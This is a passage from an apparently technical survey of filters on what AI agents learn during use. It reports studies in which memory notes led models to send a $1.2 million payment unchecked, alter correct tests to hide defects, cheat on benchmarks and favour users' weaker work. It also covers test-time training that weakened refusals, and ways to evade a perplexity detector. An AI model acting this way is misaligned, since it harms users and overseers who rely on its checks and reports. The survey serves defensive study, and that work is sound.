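An agent can also learn from feedback without any change to its weights. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents 97 customer service tasks at a simulated bank, four times each. After each attempt, the agent wrote a short rule to its external memory about what to do in a given situation. In one version of the experiment the agent found out only whether it had succeeded, while in another it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

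| Model | No memory | Verdict only | Verdict and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

The figures are success rates over all four attempts. The agents without memory could already search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents, so the gains came from the feedback.

The system limits what the agent may learn from a score. The agent can't commit anything to memory during a conversation, which keeps out mistakes that it is confident about at the time. After a failure with no correction, it may record only what to avoid, because the verdict doesn't indicate what would have worked. Reinforcement learning can't enforce this rule as directly, because an update that makes a failed response less likely makes the other responses more likely, including ones that nobody has tested.

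However, the feedback in this experiment was always right. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that in real use it can be late, missing or wrong, but leave that problem to other parts of their system. One false report of success would turn a bad method into a recommended rule. The rule could also spread, since the memories were useful to other models. Mistral Large, for example, succeeded 28.9% of the time when it read the rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had collected. A reviewer could at least find and delete the rule.

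*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight learning methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B, and its results suggest when noisy scores do the most damage. The scores were reliable when the task was to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia. On that task, GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, adapted best of the methods that fully retrain the weights. It gained up to 6.2 points at one stage without losing facts that had stayed the same.

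In another task, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether the share price would rise over the next 30 days. Share prices move for many reasons not in the report, so a sound analysis often earned a bad score. GRPO generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the others, so a noisy score can make it reinforce the wrong ones. Accuracy with GRPO fell for both past and future years.

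Rewriting the model's instructions instead of changing its weights did not solve the problem of noise. Two methods that did this also performed badly on future years, and one of them filled the instructions with generic financial advice.

### The EU's rule on feedback loops

In the European Union, some developers will have a legal duty to control what their systems learn in use. Article 15 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so it would not normally apply to a coding assistant. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, if high-risk systems continue to learn after sale, their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The wording covers learning of any kind, not only changes to the weights. It is less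 clear whether "biased" would include a habit like flattery.

A separate paragraph on attacks requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour, and lists measures against data poisoning "where appropriate". Planted ratings fit that description fairly well, although a user who votes dishonestly is authorised to vote. Notes planted in an agent's memory fit less well, because the paragraph describes poisoning as manipulation of the training data.

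These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

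Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, except for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030. A system that changes only by learning from its users might therefore stay exempt, since learning would change its behaviour but not its design. The amendments also treat some systems as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they satisfy certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. That provision would cover data poisoning but not feedback loops, which Article 15 treats as a matter of robustness.

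## Screening test-time training

In test-time training, the model learns from a request while the user waits for the answer, so any filter has to finish within that wait.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the developer pastes part of the stranger's upgrade guide into a request and asks what to change. An ordinary model would start to answer. With test-time training, the software first measures how badly the model predicts the words of the request itself:

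L(x; θ) = −Σ log p(x_j | x₁, …, x_{j−1})

It then changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(x; θ)

After one or a few such steps, the model answers using the new weights θ′, and the software usually restores θ before the next request. Some methods train on related examples, such as retrieved documents, instead of the request. *Select-TTT* (2026) describes another form, in which a small set of "fast weights" can change with every token the model reads. A filter outside such a model would have to examine the text before the model starts reading.

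Most checks for fine-tuning don't work for test-time training. No training set exists before the request arrives, so a filter has no batch to search for patterns, and no person can review an update that has to finish in seconds. The filter also can't discard the material, because the model needs to read the request to answer it.

The filter can let the model answer without learning. A false alarm therefore does little harm, because the user still gets an answer from the original model. If the software was going to restore the weights anyway, skipping the update loses nothing of lasting value.

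The harm from a bad update that the filter misses depends on how long the change lasts. If the software restores the original weights θ after every answer, the update directly affects only one answer. Other systems keep the changed weights for a whole conversation, a whole task or indefinitely, so a bad update also affects later requests, possibly from other people.

### Training on the bare request

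Even an update that lasts for one request can weaken a model's refusals. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, gave seven open-weight models 50 harmful requests. In one version of the experiment, each model trained on a request alone, then answered it ten times before the software restored the model's weights. Averaged over the models, the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer rose from 4% without training to 17% with it.

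| Model | No update | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 26% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 38% | 16% | 4% | 14% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 0% | 22% | 22% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 8% |

The 17% figure uses the worst result for each model. The effect was smaller at any fixed number of steps, averaging about 13% after one step and 6% after ten. Antonelli and colleagues also tuned the learning rates to make a hostile kind of update succeed, so a service that tuned them for accuracy might see a smaller effect.

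The two largest models hardly changed. Llama 3 70B rose by four percentage points, which amounts to two requests. But size did not fully protect a model, since Qwen3 32B rose from 10% to 25% on a separate set of 48 requests about weapons and illegal drugs.

On Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, training on the bare request had no effect on Qwen3 8B or the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. This is weak evidence that the service prevents the problem, because the reported figures are for five and ten steps. Qwen3 8B had barely changed by then in the researchers' own runs either. Adding hostile examples to the update raised the average for the seven models to about 95%, while placing the same examples in the context without an update produced only 11%.

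These figures exclude incoherent answers. Test-time training can make a model agree to a request in its first line and then repeat itself or produce nonsense. A judge model labelled all 50 examples of such output as harmful, so Antonelli and colleagues added a coherence check. A filter that judges a model's answers after an update would need a similar check.

Nobody had planted anything in the bare requests, so a filter for hidden commands or untrusted sources would have found nothing. A classifier for harmful requests could still help if the software skipped the update whenever the classifier flagged a request. The model would then refuse as often as it did before.

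### A perplexity test before the answer

Antonelli and colleagues also propose a detector that checks how the update changed the model, without reading the request. It is an effect test like those for fine-tuning, but it runs on every request.

The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions q_i, each with the opening words t_i of an answer that complies. After the update, the software measures how much the perplexity of each answer has fallen:

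D_i = PPL_θ(t_i | q_i) − PPL_θ′(t_i | q_i)

A positive D_i means that the update has made the harmful answer less surprising to the model. The software then divides the average by the standard deviation,

d = mean(D) / sd(D)

and flags the update if d is above a threshold. A small drop across nearly all the answers can therefore score higher than a large drop in a few. If the average drop is 8 and the standard deviation is 10, d is 0.8. That would trigger an alarm for Qwen3 8B, whose threshold was 0.77, but not for Qwen2.5 1.5B, whose threshold was 0.91. The provider has to set the threshold separately for each model.

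On four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the detector caught every harmful update and flagged at most 2% of the harmless ones. All of these updates used added examples, which came from harmful requests for the harmful updates and from ordinary instructions and maths problems for the harmless ones. Antonelli and colleagues did not test the detector on updates from bare requests, where the training had a much weaker effect, so it might miss many of those.

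The test needs two extra forward passes (runs of the model without training) over the private set and a comparison set of 100 maths questions. If the software always returns to the same θ, the provider could measure the original model once and store the results. The pass with θ′ would still have to happen between the update and the answer.

The detector also depends on keeping its questions secret. An attacker who knows or guesses them could look for an update that barely changes the model's perplexity on them. An attacker who controls the training objective could add a penalty for changing perplexity on similar public questions. The researchers left such attacks to future work. They took their own questions from a public benchmark, so a provider would have to write new ones and keep them private.

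### Changes that last a conversation

Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, tested the same detector on a simulated chat service that trains an adapter on each message after answering it and keeps the changes until the conversation ends. Each of the 100 hostile conversations led gradually through eleven messages to a harmful request in the twelfth. On average across four models, the share of harmful requests answered was 13 percentage points higher with training than with the same messages and no training. When the model had ten attempts at the last answer, the increase was 22 points.

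The detector could not distinguish hostile conversations from ordinary ones in these tests. On Qwen3-8B, Feng and colleagues compared the original weights with those in place just before the last request. With the published threshold, the detector flagged none of the 100 hostile conversations, although 73 had succeeded. Testing every update separately and using the highest score flagged 80% of the hostile conversations and 81% of 400 ordinary ones. When they raised the threshold to allow at most 2% false alarms, the detector flagged nothing.

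The detector probably failed because its questions were about the wrong subjects. Without the conversation in its context, the adapted model answered the harmful request from its own conversation 8% of the time and requests from other conversations 2% of the time. The original model answered 1%. The updates had mainly affected one subject, while the detector's private set covered many. More questions would help only if they happened to cover the attacker's subject.

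A content classifier that checked each message separately did much better. It flagged all 100 hostile conversations before the last request, on average at about the seventh message. However, Feng and colleagues do not report its false alarm rate, so its practical value is uncertain.

The classifier had an advantage because the messages that caused the increase were openly harmful. Most of the increase disappeared when the service answered the original messages but trained on harmless ones about the same subject. It also disappeared when the service trained on harmful messages about another subject. The updates did not consistently help two other kinds of hostile conversation, which avoided openly harmful text before the last message.

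The training method already had a filter of its own, which selects text for efficiency. It trains on a message only if the log-perplexity s is above a threshold τ, and gives it the weight

w = λ · e^(s − τ)

where λ is a constant. The most surprising messages therefore have the most influence. With τ set to 3, this rule skipped at most 2% of the hostile messages for each model, and it changed the success rates by no more than four percentage points compared with a threshold of 0. A rule that picks out text with much to teach can also pick out text that teaches the wrong thing.

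Restoring the original weights partway through a conversation doesn't undo all the effects of an update. Feng and colleagues gave the original Qwen3-8B the conversations that the adapted model had produced. With ten attempts at the last answer, the original model answered 80% of the harmful requests, compared with 67% when the whole conversation ran without updates and 85% with the adapted weights. For single answers, the reset removed almost the entire increase. The adapted model's earlier answers were still in the context and continued to influence the original model, so a service that discovers a bad update late should discard the answers that followed it as well as the weights.

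The effects of a temporary weight update can outlast it, because the agent acts while the update is in place. It may write a note to external memory or edit a file, and resetting the weights undoes neither. The agent's notes therefore need their own filter even if every update is temporary.

### Repeated text during a task

The filter that Wang and colleagues use against repetition also limits how much a passage can teach by entering many updates. It gives each token the weight

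w = max(0.05, 1/(1 + f))

where f is the largest number of times that any three-token sequence containing the token has appeared in earlier updates. If a sentence from the stranger's guide occurred once in each of 20 updates, its weights would be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/20. They add up to about 3.6, compared with 20 without the filter. But the sentence has full weight the first time, and a reworded version would have nearly full weight again. The filter limits repetition whether the text is true or false.

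Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated household tasks with Qwen3.5-9B. The model completed 50.7% of the tasks without any training. When it trained on its own reasoning and actions, it completed 53.1% without a filter, 53.8% when the software skipped repetitive updates entirely, and 55.7% when the software used the weights instead. The standard errors are between 0.8 and 1.9 points, so it is uncertain which of the two filters works better.

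The filter had a clearer effect on how far the model moved from its original behaviour. KL divergence measures this distance and is 0 when two models agree on the probability of every possible output. On failed tasks, it rose above 2.0 without a filter and stayed below 0.5 with the weights. A rise in KL divergence could trigger an early reset, although a model that is learning something useful also moves away from its original behaviour.

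### Rewards by majority vote

Test-time reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, without ratings from users. The model answers the same question many times, and the software treats the most common answer ŷ as correct. Each answer y_k then gets the reward

r(y_k) = 1 if y_k = ŷ, otherwise 0

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a model receives other prompts along with the maths problems this method is meant for. They trained five small models for at least 250 steps, using 64 votes per prompt and keeping the changed weights from one update to the next.

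When test-time training included prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, it tended to amplify what the model already did. Qwen2.5 1.5B gave harmful answers to 36% of one set of such prompts before training and 2% afterwards. On another set, the rate rose from 82% to 94%.

This pattern had exceptions. Qwen2.5 0.5B complied with 74% of the prompts in one set before training and with none afterwards. Khattar and colleagues point out that the software used the last token of each answer as its vote. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, while the endings of harmful answers vary more, so refusals can win the vote more easily. It may be more accurate to say that the method amplifies whatever produces the most uniform votes. Harmful answers became less common in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt set, but in all 15, maths accuracy ended between 1.5 and 14 percentage points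 lower than after training on maths alone. Some models began giving stock phrases instead of solutions.

Khattar and colleagues found that adding 50 harmless prompts from a public collection made the models comply with harmful prompts more often.

| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Maths accuracy, trained on maths only | Maths accuracy, instructions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
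| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27% | 38% | 14.8% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22% | 25% | 37.7% | 33.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9% | 22% | 11.0% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4% | 20% | 31.5% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% | 3% | 11.0% | 9.5% |

The researchers think the rewards made the models better at following all kinds of instructions, including harmful ones. A classifier that screens for harmful text would have let all 50 prompts through.

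One tested filter gives no reward to any answer if the majority answer is not a number. All the answers then score the same, so training does not favour any of them. This worked on Qwen2.5 0.5B when the harmful prompts arrived separately from the maths problems. The model's refusals did not change, and it lost no accuracy.

The filter failed on both Qwen models when a prompt combined a harmful request with a maths problem. The response ended in a number, so the filter allowed a reward, and training reinforced the whole response, including the harmful part. Without a filter, prompts of this kind had raised Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful answers from about 1% to 45% and reduced its maths accuracy to 3.3%. A rule that admits only numbers would also prevent an agent from learning most of what it could from its work, such as a correction about a template, which has no numerical answer.

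Another option is to filter by the strength of the majority. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the most common answer only if agreement is strong, and penalises answers that are both rare and uncertain. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two errors, and this method addresses the one in which a small sample happens to favour an answer the model doesn't usually give. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. A majority vote over five samples is wrong about 32% of the time, compared with about 5% over 64 samples.

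The other error occurs when the model's usual answer is wrong. If the percentages in the example are reversed, 64 votes pick the wrong answer about 95% of the time. Neither more votes nor a stricter majority can correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. If the model consistently refused to do harmless work, those refusals would also pass the filter.

### Updates that nobody resets

When changes persist, a filter also has to consider how each update combines with earlier ones. Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Update Counts*, describe persistent learning with a gate g that is either open or closed at each step. In simplified form:

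θ_{t+1} = F(θ_t, x_t) if g_t = 1, otherwise θ_t

An admission filter would set g. Zhao and colleagues also keep an ordered log of the updates before each answer, because the number of updates alone can be misleading. In one model, accuracy ranged from 19.7% to 34.2% across 24 schedules that had the same number of updates but distributed them differently among the layers. Limiting the number of updates per source therefore only roughly limits that source's influence. An operator could also use the log to find which saved copy of the weights to restore after a bad update.

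An effect test immediately after an update may not show what the model will do later. In all six tests that Zhao and colleagues ran with adapters, the models learned the new facts but did not meet the requirements for remembering them later or for leaving unrelated answers unchanged. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single training step made three sizes of Qwen3 better at predicting an invented fact, but the models never produced the fact when asked an open question about it. One update on the stranger's guide might therefore lower the perplexity of the false settings address without making the agent use it. Direct questions about the lesson, like those used on a fine-tuned model, would reveal this. A filter for persistent updates would also have to repeat the questions after later updates and add others on unrelated subjects.

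## Harmless-looking data that changes behaviour for the worse

Fifty harmless prompts made Khattar and colleagues' models comply more often with harmful requests, and a filter could have found no fault in the prompts. Other training sets and memories also make an agent worse even though every item is acceptable by itself. To catch such data, a filter has to check something other than the text, such as which model wrote it, how learning from it changes the agent, or how widely the agent applies it.

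### Traits in unrelated text

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tuned a copy of the same model, without the owl instruction, on the remaining lists. This student chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers trained to misbehave also passed on their misbehaviour through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

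A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain this. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and training has moved the teacher a little way, Δ_T. If the student takes one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes, its own change Δ_S satisfies

Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. The theorem covers only one tiny step and does not give the size of the effect.

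The effect also occurs with data other than numbers. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, passed on animal preferences through lists of names and minerals, reasoning about everyday questions, and news summaries. The summaries transmitted a preference for whales almost perfectly but didn't transmit one for giraffes at all, and nobody has explained the difference. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that unrelated answers can also transmit a skill, counting letters.

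### Faithful paraphrases

A pipeline that learns from logs may have a model rewrite each session as a clean training example. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether one model can pass a trait to another through paraphrasing alone. Their teacher, GPT-4.1 nano instructed to love a certain animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A judge model kept only paraphrases that scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. The student, also GPT-4.1 nano, trained on 10,000 of the paraphrases.

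A student trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of unrelated sentences chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The difference was still 18.1 points when the dolphin-loving teacher faithfully paraphrased thousands of sentences that described dolphins as unpleasant. For eagles, the differences were 11.1 points with unrelated sentences and 12.8 with insulting ones.

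The effect was much weaker for elephants and wolves and not statistically significant for owls. No person checked the paraphrases systematically, so slight differences in meaning may remain. But a second judge rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases, and among those rejected, Gisler and colleagues found just seven softened or reversed statements about dolphins.

Rewording suspicious data is not a reliable fix either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that student models often acquired the trait even from paraphrased data. In the same paper, a modified training procedure called liminal training suppressed the trait and kept much of the intended learning.

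### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains an adapter. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have, and α sets its scale.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning peaked at middle LoRA ranks, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they concluded that LoRA caused it.

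Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the peak to that experiment's use of one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transmitted the trait best. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. With 500,000 lists, however, training all the weights also transmitted the preference strongly. LoRA therefore greatly reduces the data needed for transmission but does not cause it.

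Feng and colleagues suggest that any restriction on training favours simple changes to the model, and that a fondness for cats is a simpler change than memorising thousands of lists. Penalties that keep the weights near their starting point, which a cautious developer might add for safety, also strengthened the effect. Adapters are common in test-time training, so a dataset that did no harm in full fine-tuning could still change an agent that learns through an adapter.

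Nief and colleagues also found that, regardless of rank, a student shows the trait more often with the system prompt (standing instructions) from its training. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. A deployed agent usually keeps the same system prompt, so the drop offers little protection, and a safety test with a different prompt could miss the trait.

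### How much the shared model matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers when the teacher and student had different base models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked for weaker effects in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained many small students on numbers from a teacher that preferred a target animal, and trained control students on numbers from a teacher without that preference. They then counted the students that preferred the animal more than every control student did.

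| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
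| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect thus doesn't require a shared base model, but it is usually small without one. Some of the larger gains between Pythia models also came after training long enough to harm the students' general language ability. A few experiments with ordinary prose had found stronger transfer between different models. Feng and colleagues cite later work that attributes this to faint traces of the preference in the text, which a careful reader can often detect.

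Whether the teacher and student shared a model mattered less in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. The bear preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs of matching models did not consistently transfer it better. A text filter has even less evidence to find here, because the student writes all the text and the trait comes through the teacher's probabilities. When Tang and colleagues limited training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and excluded animal names, the effect fell sharply, but some of it remained between copies of one model.

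### Tracing the trait to individual examples

Data attribution, which traces a behaviour back to training examples, in principle needs no visible fault in the text. In one common form, the score of example z for an answer q that shows the trait is

influence(z) = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q)

where L is the loss and H describes how the loss curves as the weights change. A high score means that training on z should make q more likely.

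In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods on models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The best one, EK-FAC, worked well on the 3-billion model when the trait was a preference for dogs. Training on the 30% of lists with the highest scores had the full effect, while training on only the lists with the lowest scores left the student with a weaker preference for dogs than the original model had. For elephants, EK-FAC separated the lists much less clearly on the same model. On the 7-billion model, scores for whole lists were nearly useless for every animal except dogs.

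Scores for single tokens were more reliable than scores for whole examples, probably because only a few tokens in each list carry the trait. But a filter that admits or rejects whole examples needs the less reliable scores. Tokens where teachers with different preferences would have continued differently gave an even better signal, but finding them requires several comparison teachers. Weckbecker and colleagues also had to know which animal to ask about, and they calculated the scores from a model that had already acquired the preference. Their method is therefore better suited to cleaning a dataset after somebody has found a fault than to screening it beforehand.

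### STIFLE

Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, does not need to know the trait. A developer takes several datasets that one teacher wrote for different tasks and fine-tunes a copy of the same base model on each. The resulting changes to the weights differ from task to task, except that each should contain the teacher's trait to about the same degree. With Δ̄ as the average change and S as the matrix that describes how the changes vary, STIFLE estimates the trait's direction as

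û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

Suppose the changes average 5 along a direction for some skill, with a variance of 4, and average 1 along the trait's direction, with a variance of 0.01. The plain average points mostly towards the skill. If the two directions vary independently, dividing each average by its variance gives 1.25 for the skill and 100 for the trait.

In tests with Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers calculated the direction from nine tasks and subtracted it from a model trained on a tenth task. This suppressed the animal preference with almost no loss of performance on that task. When they subtracted several times too much, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions. A developer could use this to find out what the trait is.

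STIFLE always returns a direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on one model with small adapters, and the teacher had the same instruction in every task. It might miss a trait that appears only under certain conditions, such as a backdoor. A deployed agent also learns useful things that are consistent across tasks, like a company's preferred style, and STIFLE could pick out one of those instead of a hidden trait.

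### Recording which model wrote the data

Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data come from and testing the model that wrote them. This may work where reading the data fails, because the trait is easier to observe in the teacher's behaviour than in its output. For example, asking a teacher about its favourite animal can reveal a preference that a reader could not find in 10,000 lists of numbers it wrote. With a lineage record, the developer can identify which teacher to test and check whether it shares a base model with the student. If it does, the developer has reason to be stricter.

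An agent that trains on its own logs always shares a base model with its teacher, so a rule against data from teachers with the same base model would stop it from learning at all. The record should also include the teacher's system prompt and any notes it had in memory. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment, the teacher that loved owls had ordinary weights and got its preference from a one-line instruction. If a customer's agent has an odd instruction or a bad note, training on its sessions might move the effect into the weights of a model that never sees either. The experiments make this plausible, though none of them used real agent logs.

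Testing the teacher can still miss a trait that nobody thought to ask about, and it predicts transmission imperfectly. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that expressed a love of bears either at the beginning or at the end. Both groups showed about the same preference for bears, but the teachers whose documents expressed it at the beginning passed on much less of it.

### The Memory Trap

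External memory has a similar problem, because a reader can understand every word of a note and still not foresee what the agent will do with it. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Memory Trap* with five Claude models and GPT-5.6. In one experiment, the agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a simulated high-stakes task, where the agent should have asked the user or run a further check.

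After one such chore, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a note that the user did not want to confirm actions. It later sent a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account in all ten trials. Without the note, it questioned the account every time.

In another experiment, the agent repaired ten outdated tests for correct code, and each time the right solution was to change the test. It then met cases where the test was correct and the code had a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. The table shows how often each Claude model acted unsafely in everyday tasks, and how often it changed a correct test so that the test no longer caught the defect. The transcript columns are for agents that received the full record of the earlier sessions instead of their own note.

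| Model | Unsafe action, no memory | With transcript | With own note | Defect hidden, no memory | With transcripts | With own note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 34% | 79% | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 23% | 58% | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Fable 5's low figure for hidden defects is partly due to a safety classifier, which ended 39% of the sessions in which the model had notes. Newer models were not always safer. On a benchmark whose tests can be passed only by cheating, notes from the same honest repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Sonnet 4.6's by only four points.

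Notes about users' feelings also changed how models judged work. After users who had suffered a setback asked for kindness, all five Claude models became more likely to prefer the weaker of two poems when the user had written it. After users complained that careless feedback had let errors through, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

Liang and colleagues separate two possible causes of an agent applying a lesson too widely. The note that records the lesson can be too broad, meaning that its wording covers situations in which the original exchange doesn't justify the lesson. The agent can also infer a wider rule than the note states, and so apply the note to situations its wording doesn't cover.

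Before storing a permission note, a filter could compare the note's scope, sc(m), with the scope of what the user said, sc(H). A judge model that compared 599 notes this way rated 93% of them broader than what the user had said. The average difference was about two levels on a five-level scale, which ran from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. But notes in the lower three levels led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for those at the top. GPT-5.6 wrote much narrower notes than the Claude models, and its notes still made it less careful. Rejecting broad notes would therefore remove only part of the danger.

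Transcripts usually did less harm than notes, which is a reason to store the user's exact words with their context. But on tasks where the agent had to carry out a batch of decisions marked as reviewed, transcripts were about as harmful as notes for three of the five Claude models. The researchers designed all these tasks to fall outside the scope of the notes, so the percentages do not measure how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

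### Agents that copy their own past

An agent's records of completed tasks can also mislead it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent tends to give a very similar answer, which they call experience-following. If the stored answer is wrong, the agent repeats the mistake and stores the result, so its memory then holds two bad examples.

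One study compared four policies for storing answers on three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. The strict policy stored only answers that matched the known correct one.

| What the agent stores | Hospital records | Driving | Network intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a small starting set | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| What a model judges to be good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
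| Only checked successes | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The figures are success rates. Storing everything was worse than learning nothing. For two of the three agents, the model's judgement helped far less than the strict check. A deployed agent rarely has the correct answer to compare with, though a coding agent can sometimes use tests instead.

Some records that passed the strict check were still poor examples for later tasks. Xiong and colleagues removed records that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results on average. When the strict check measured those results, removing the records raised success to 42.7%, 51.8% and 67.7%. When the model judged the results instead, the intrusion agent's success fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, so an unreliable judge can delete good records as well as admit bad ones.

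Records of successful work can also teach an agent the wrong goal. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave agents invented histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. One service agent's history linked refunds with good ratings, and the agent began to offer refunds nobody had asked for. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had scored well before over what the user or the business needed.

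In the same study, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder 480B became less cautious after ordinary work. It spent three rounds fixing software bugs and summarising the strategies it had used. With those strategies in its context, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of such requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The strategies did not have to be about harmful code to have this effect. Shao and colleagues also found that models that made up their own training tasks gradually became less safe.

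### What origin, effect and scope can catch

| Failure | Filter on origin | Filter on effect | Filter on scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trait from another model | Yes, if tests of the teacher reveal the trait | Only if a test brings out the trait | No, the text states no rule |
| Note applied too widely | No, the user really said it | Yes, on tasks unlike the original one | Partly, if the wording is too broad |
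| Past mistakes copied | No, the agent wrote the record | Yes, if later results are checked reliably | No, the new task does resemble the old one |
| Shortcuts that earned good ratings | No, the ratings are genuine | Yes, where the rating and the user's interest differ | Partly, if the record states when the shortcut applies |
| Gradual loss of refusals | No, the work is legitimate | Yes, against a fixed earlier version | No, the lessons do not mention refusals |

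Only a filter on effect could catch every kind of failure in the table, but it needs the right test. An agent would behave well if the test just repeated the task that produced a note, so the test has to put the agent in situations where the note's lesson no longer holds.

A filter also needs enough trials to detect a harmful note. Opus 4.7 acted unsafely 58% of the time with a typical permission note, so four trials would produce at least one unsafe action 97% of the time. Fable 5's rate was about 5%, so it would take around 60 trials to reach 95%. But Fable 5 acted unsafely in 1.25% of these tasks even without a note, so a filter that rejected a note after a single unsafe action in 60 trials would also reject a harmless note more than half the time. The filter would have to compare the rates with and without the note, which takes even more trials.

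Liang and colleagues propose that the software store each note with its scope, and that the agent ask the user before relying on a remembered preference for an irreversible action. This safeguard does not require judging whether the note is harmful. The agent would have to ask before sending the $1.2 million, but also before deleting an old to-do file that nobody could recover, so the user would still get some of the questions the note was meant to prevent.

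## How strict a filter should be

Any filter that stops bad lessons will also stop some good ones. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how rare bad lessons are.

### Weighing the two mistakes
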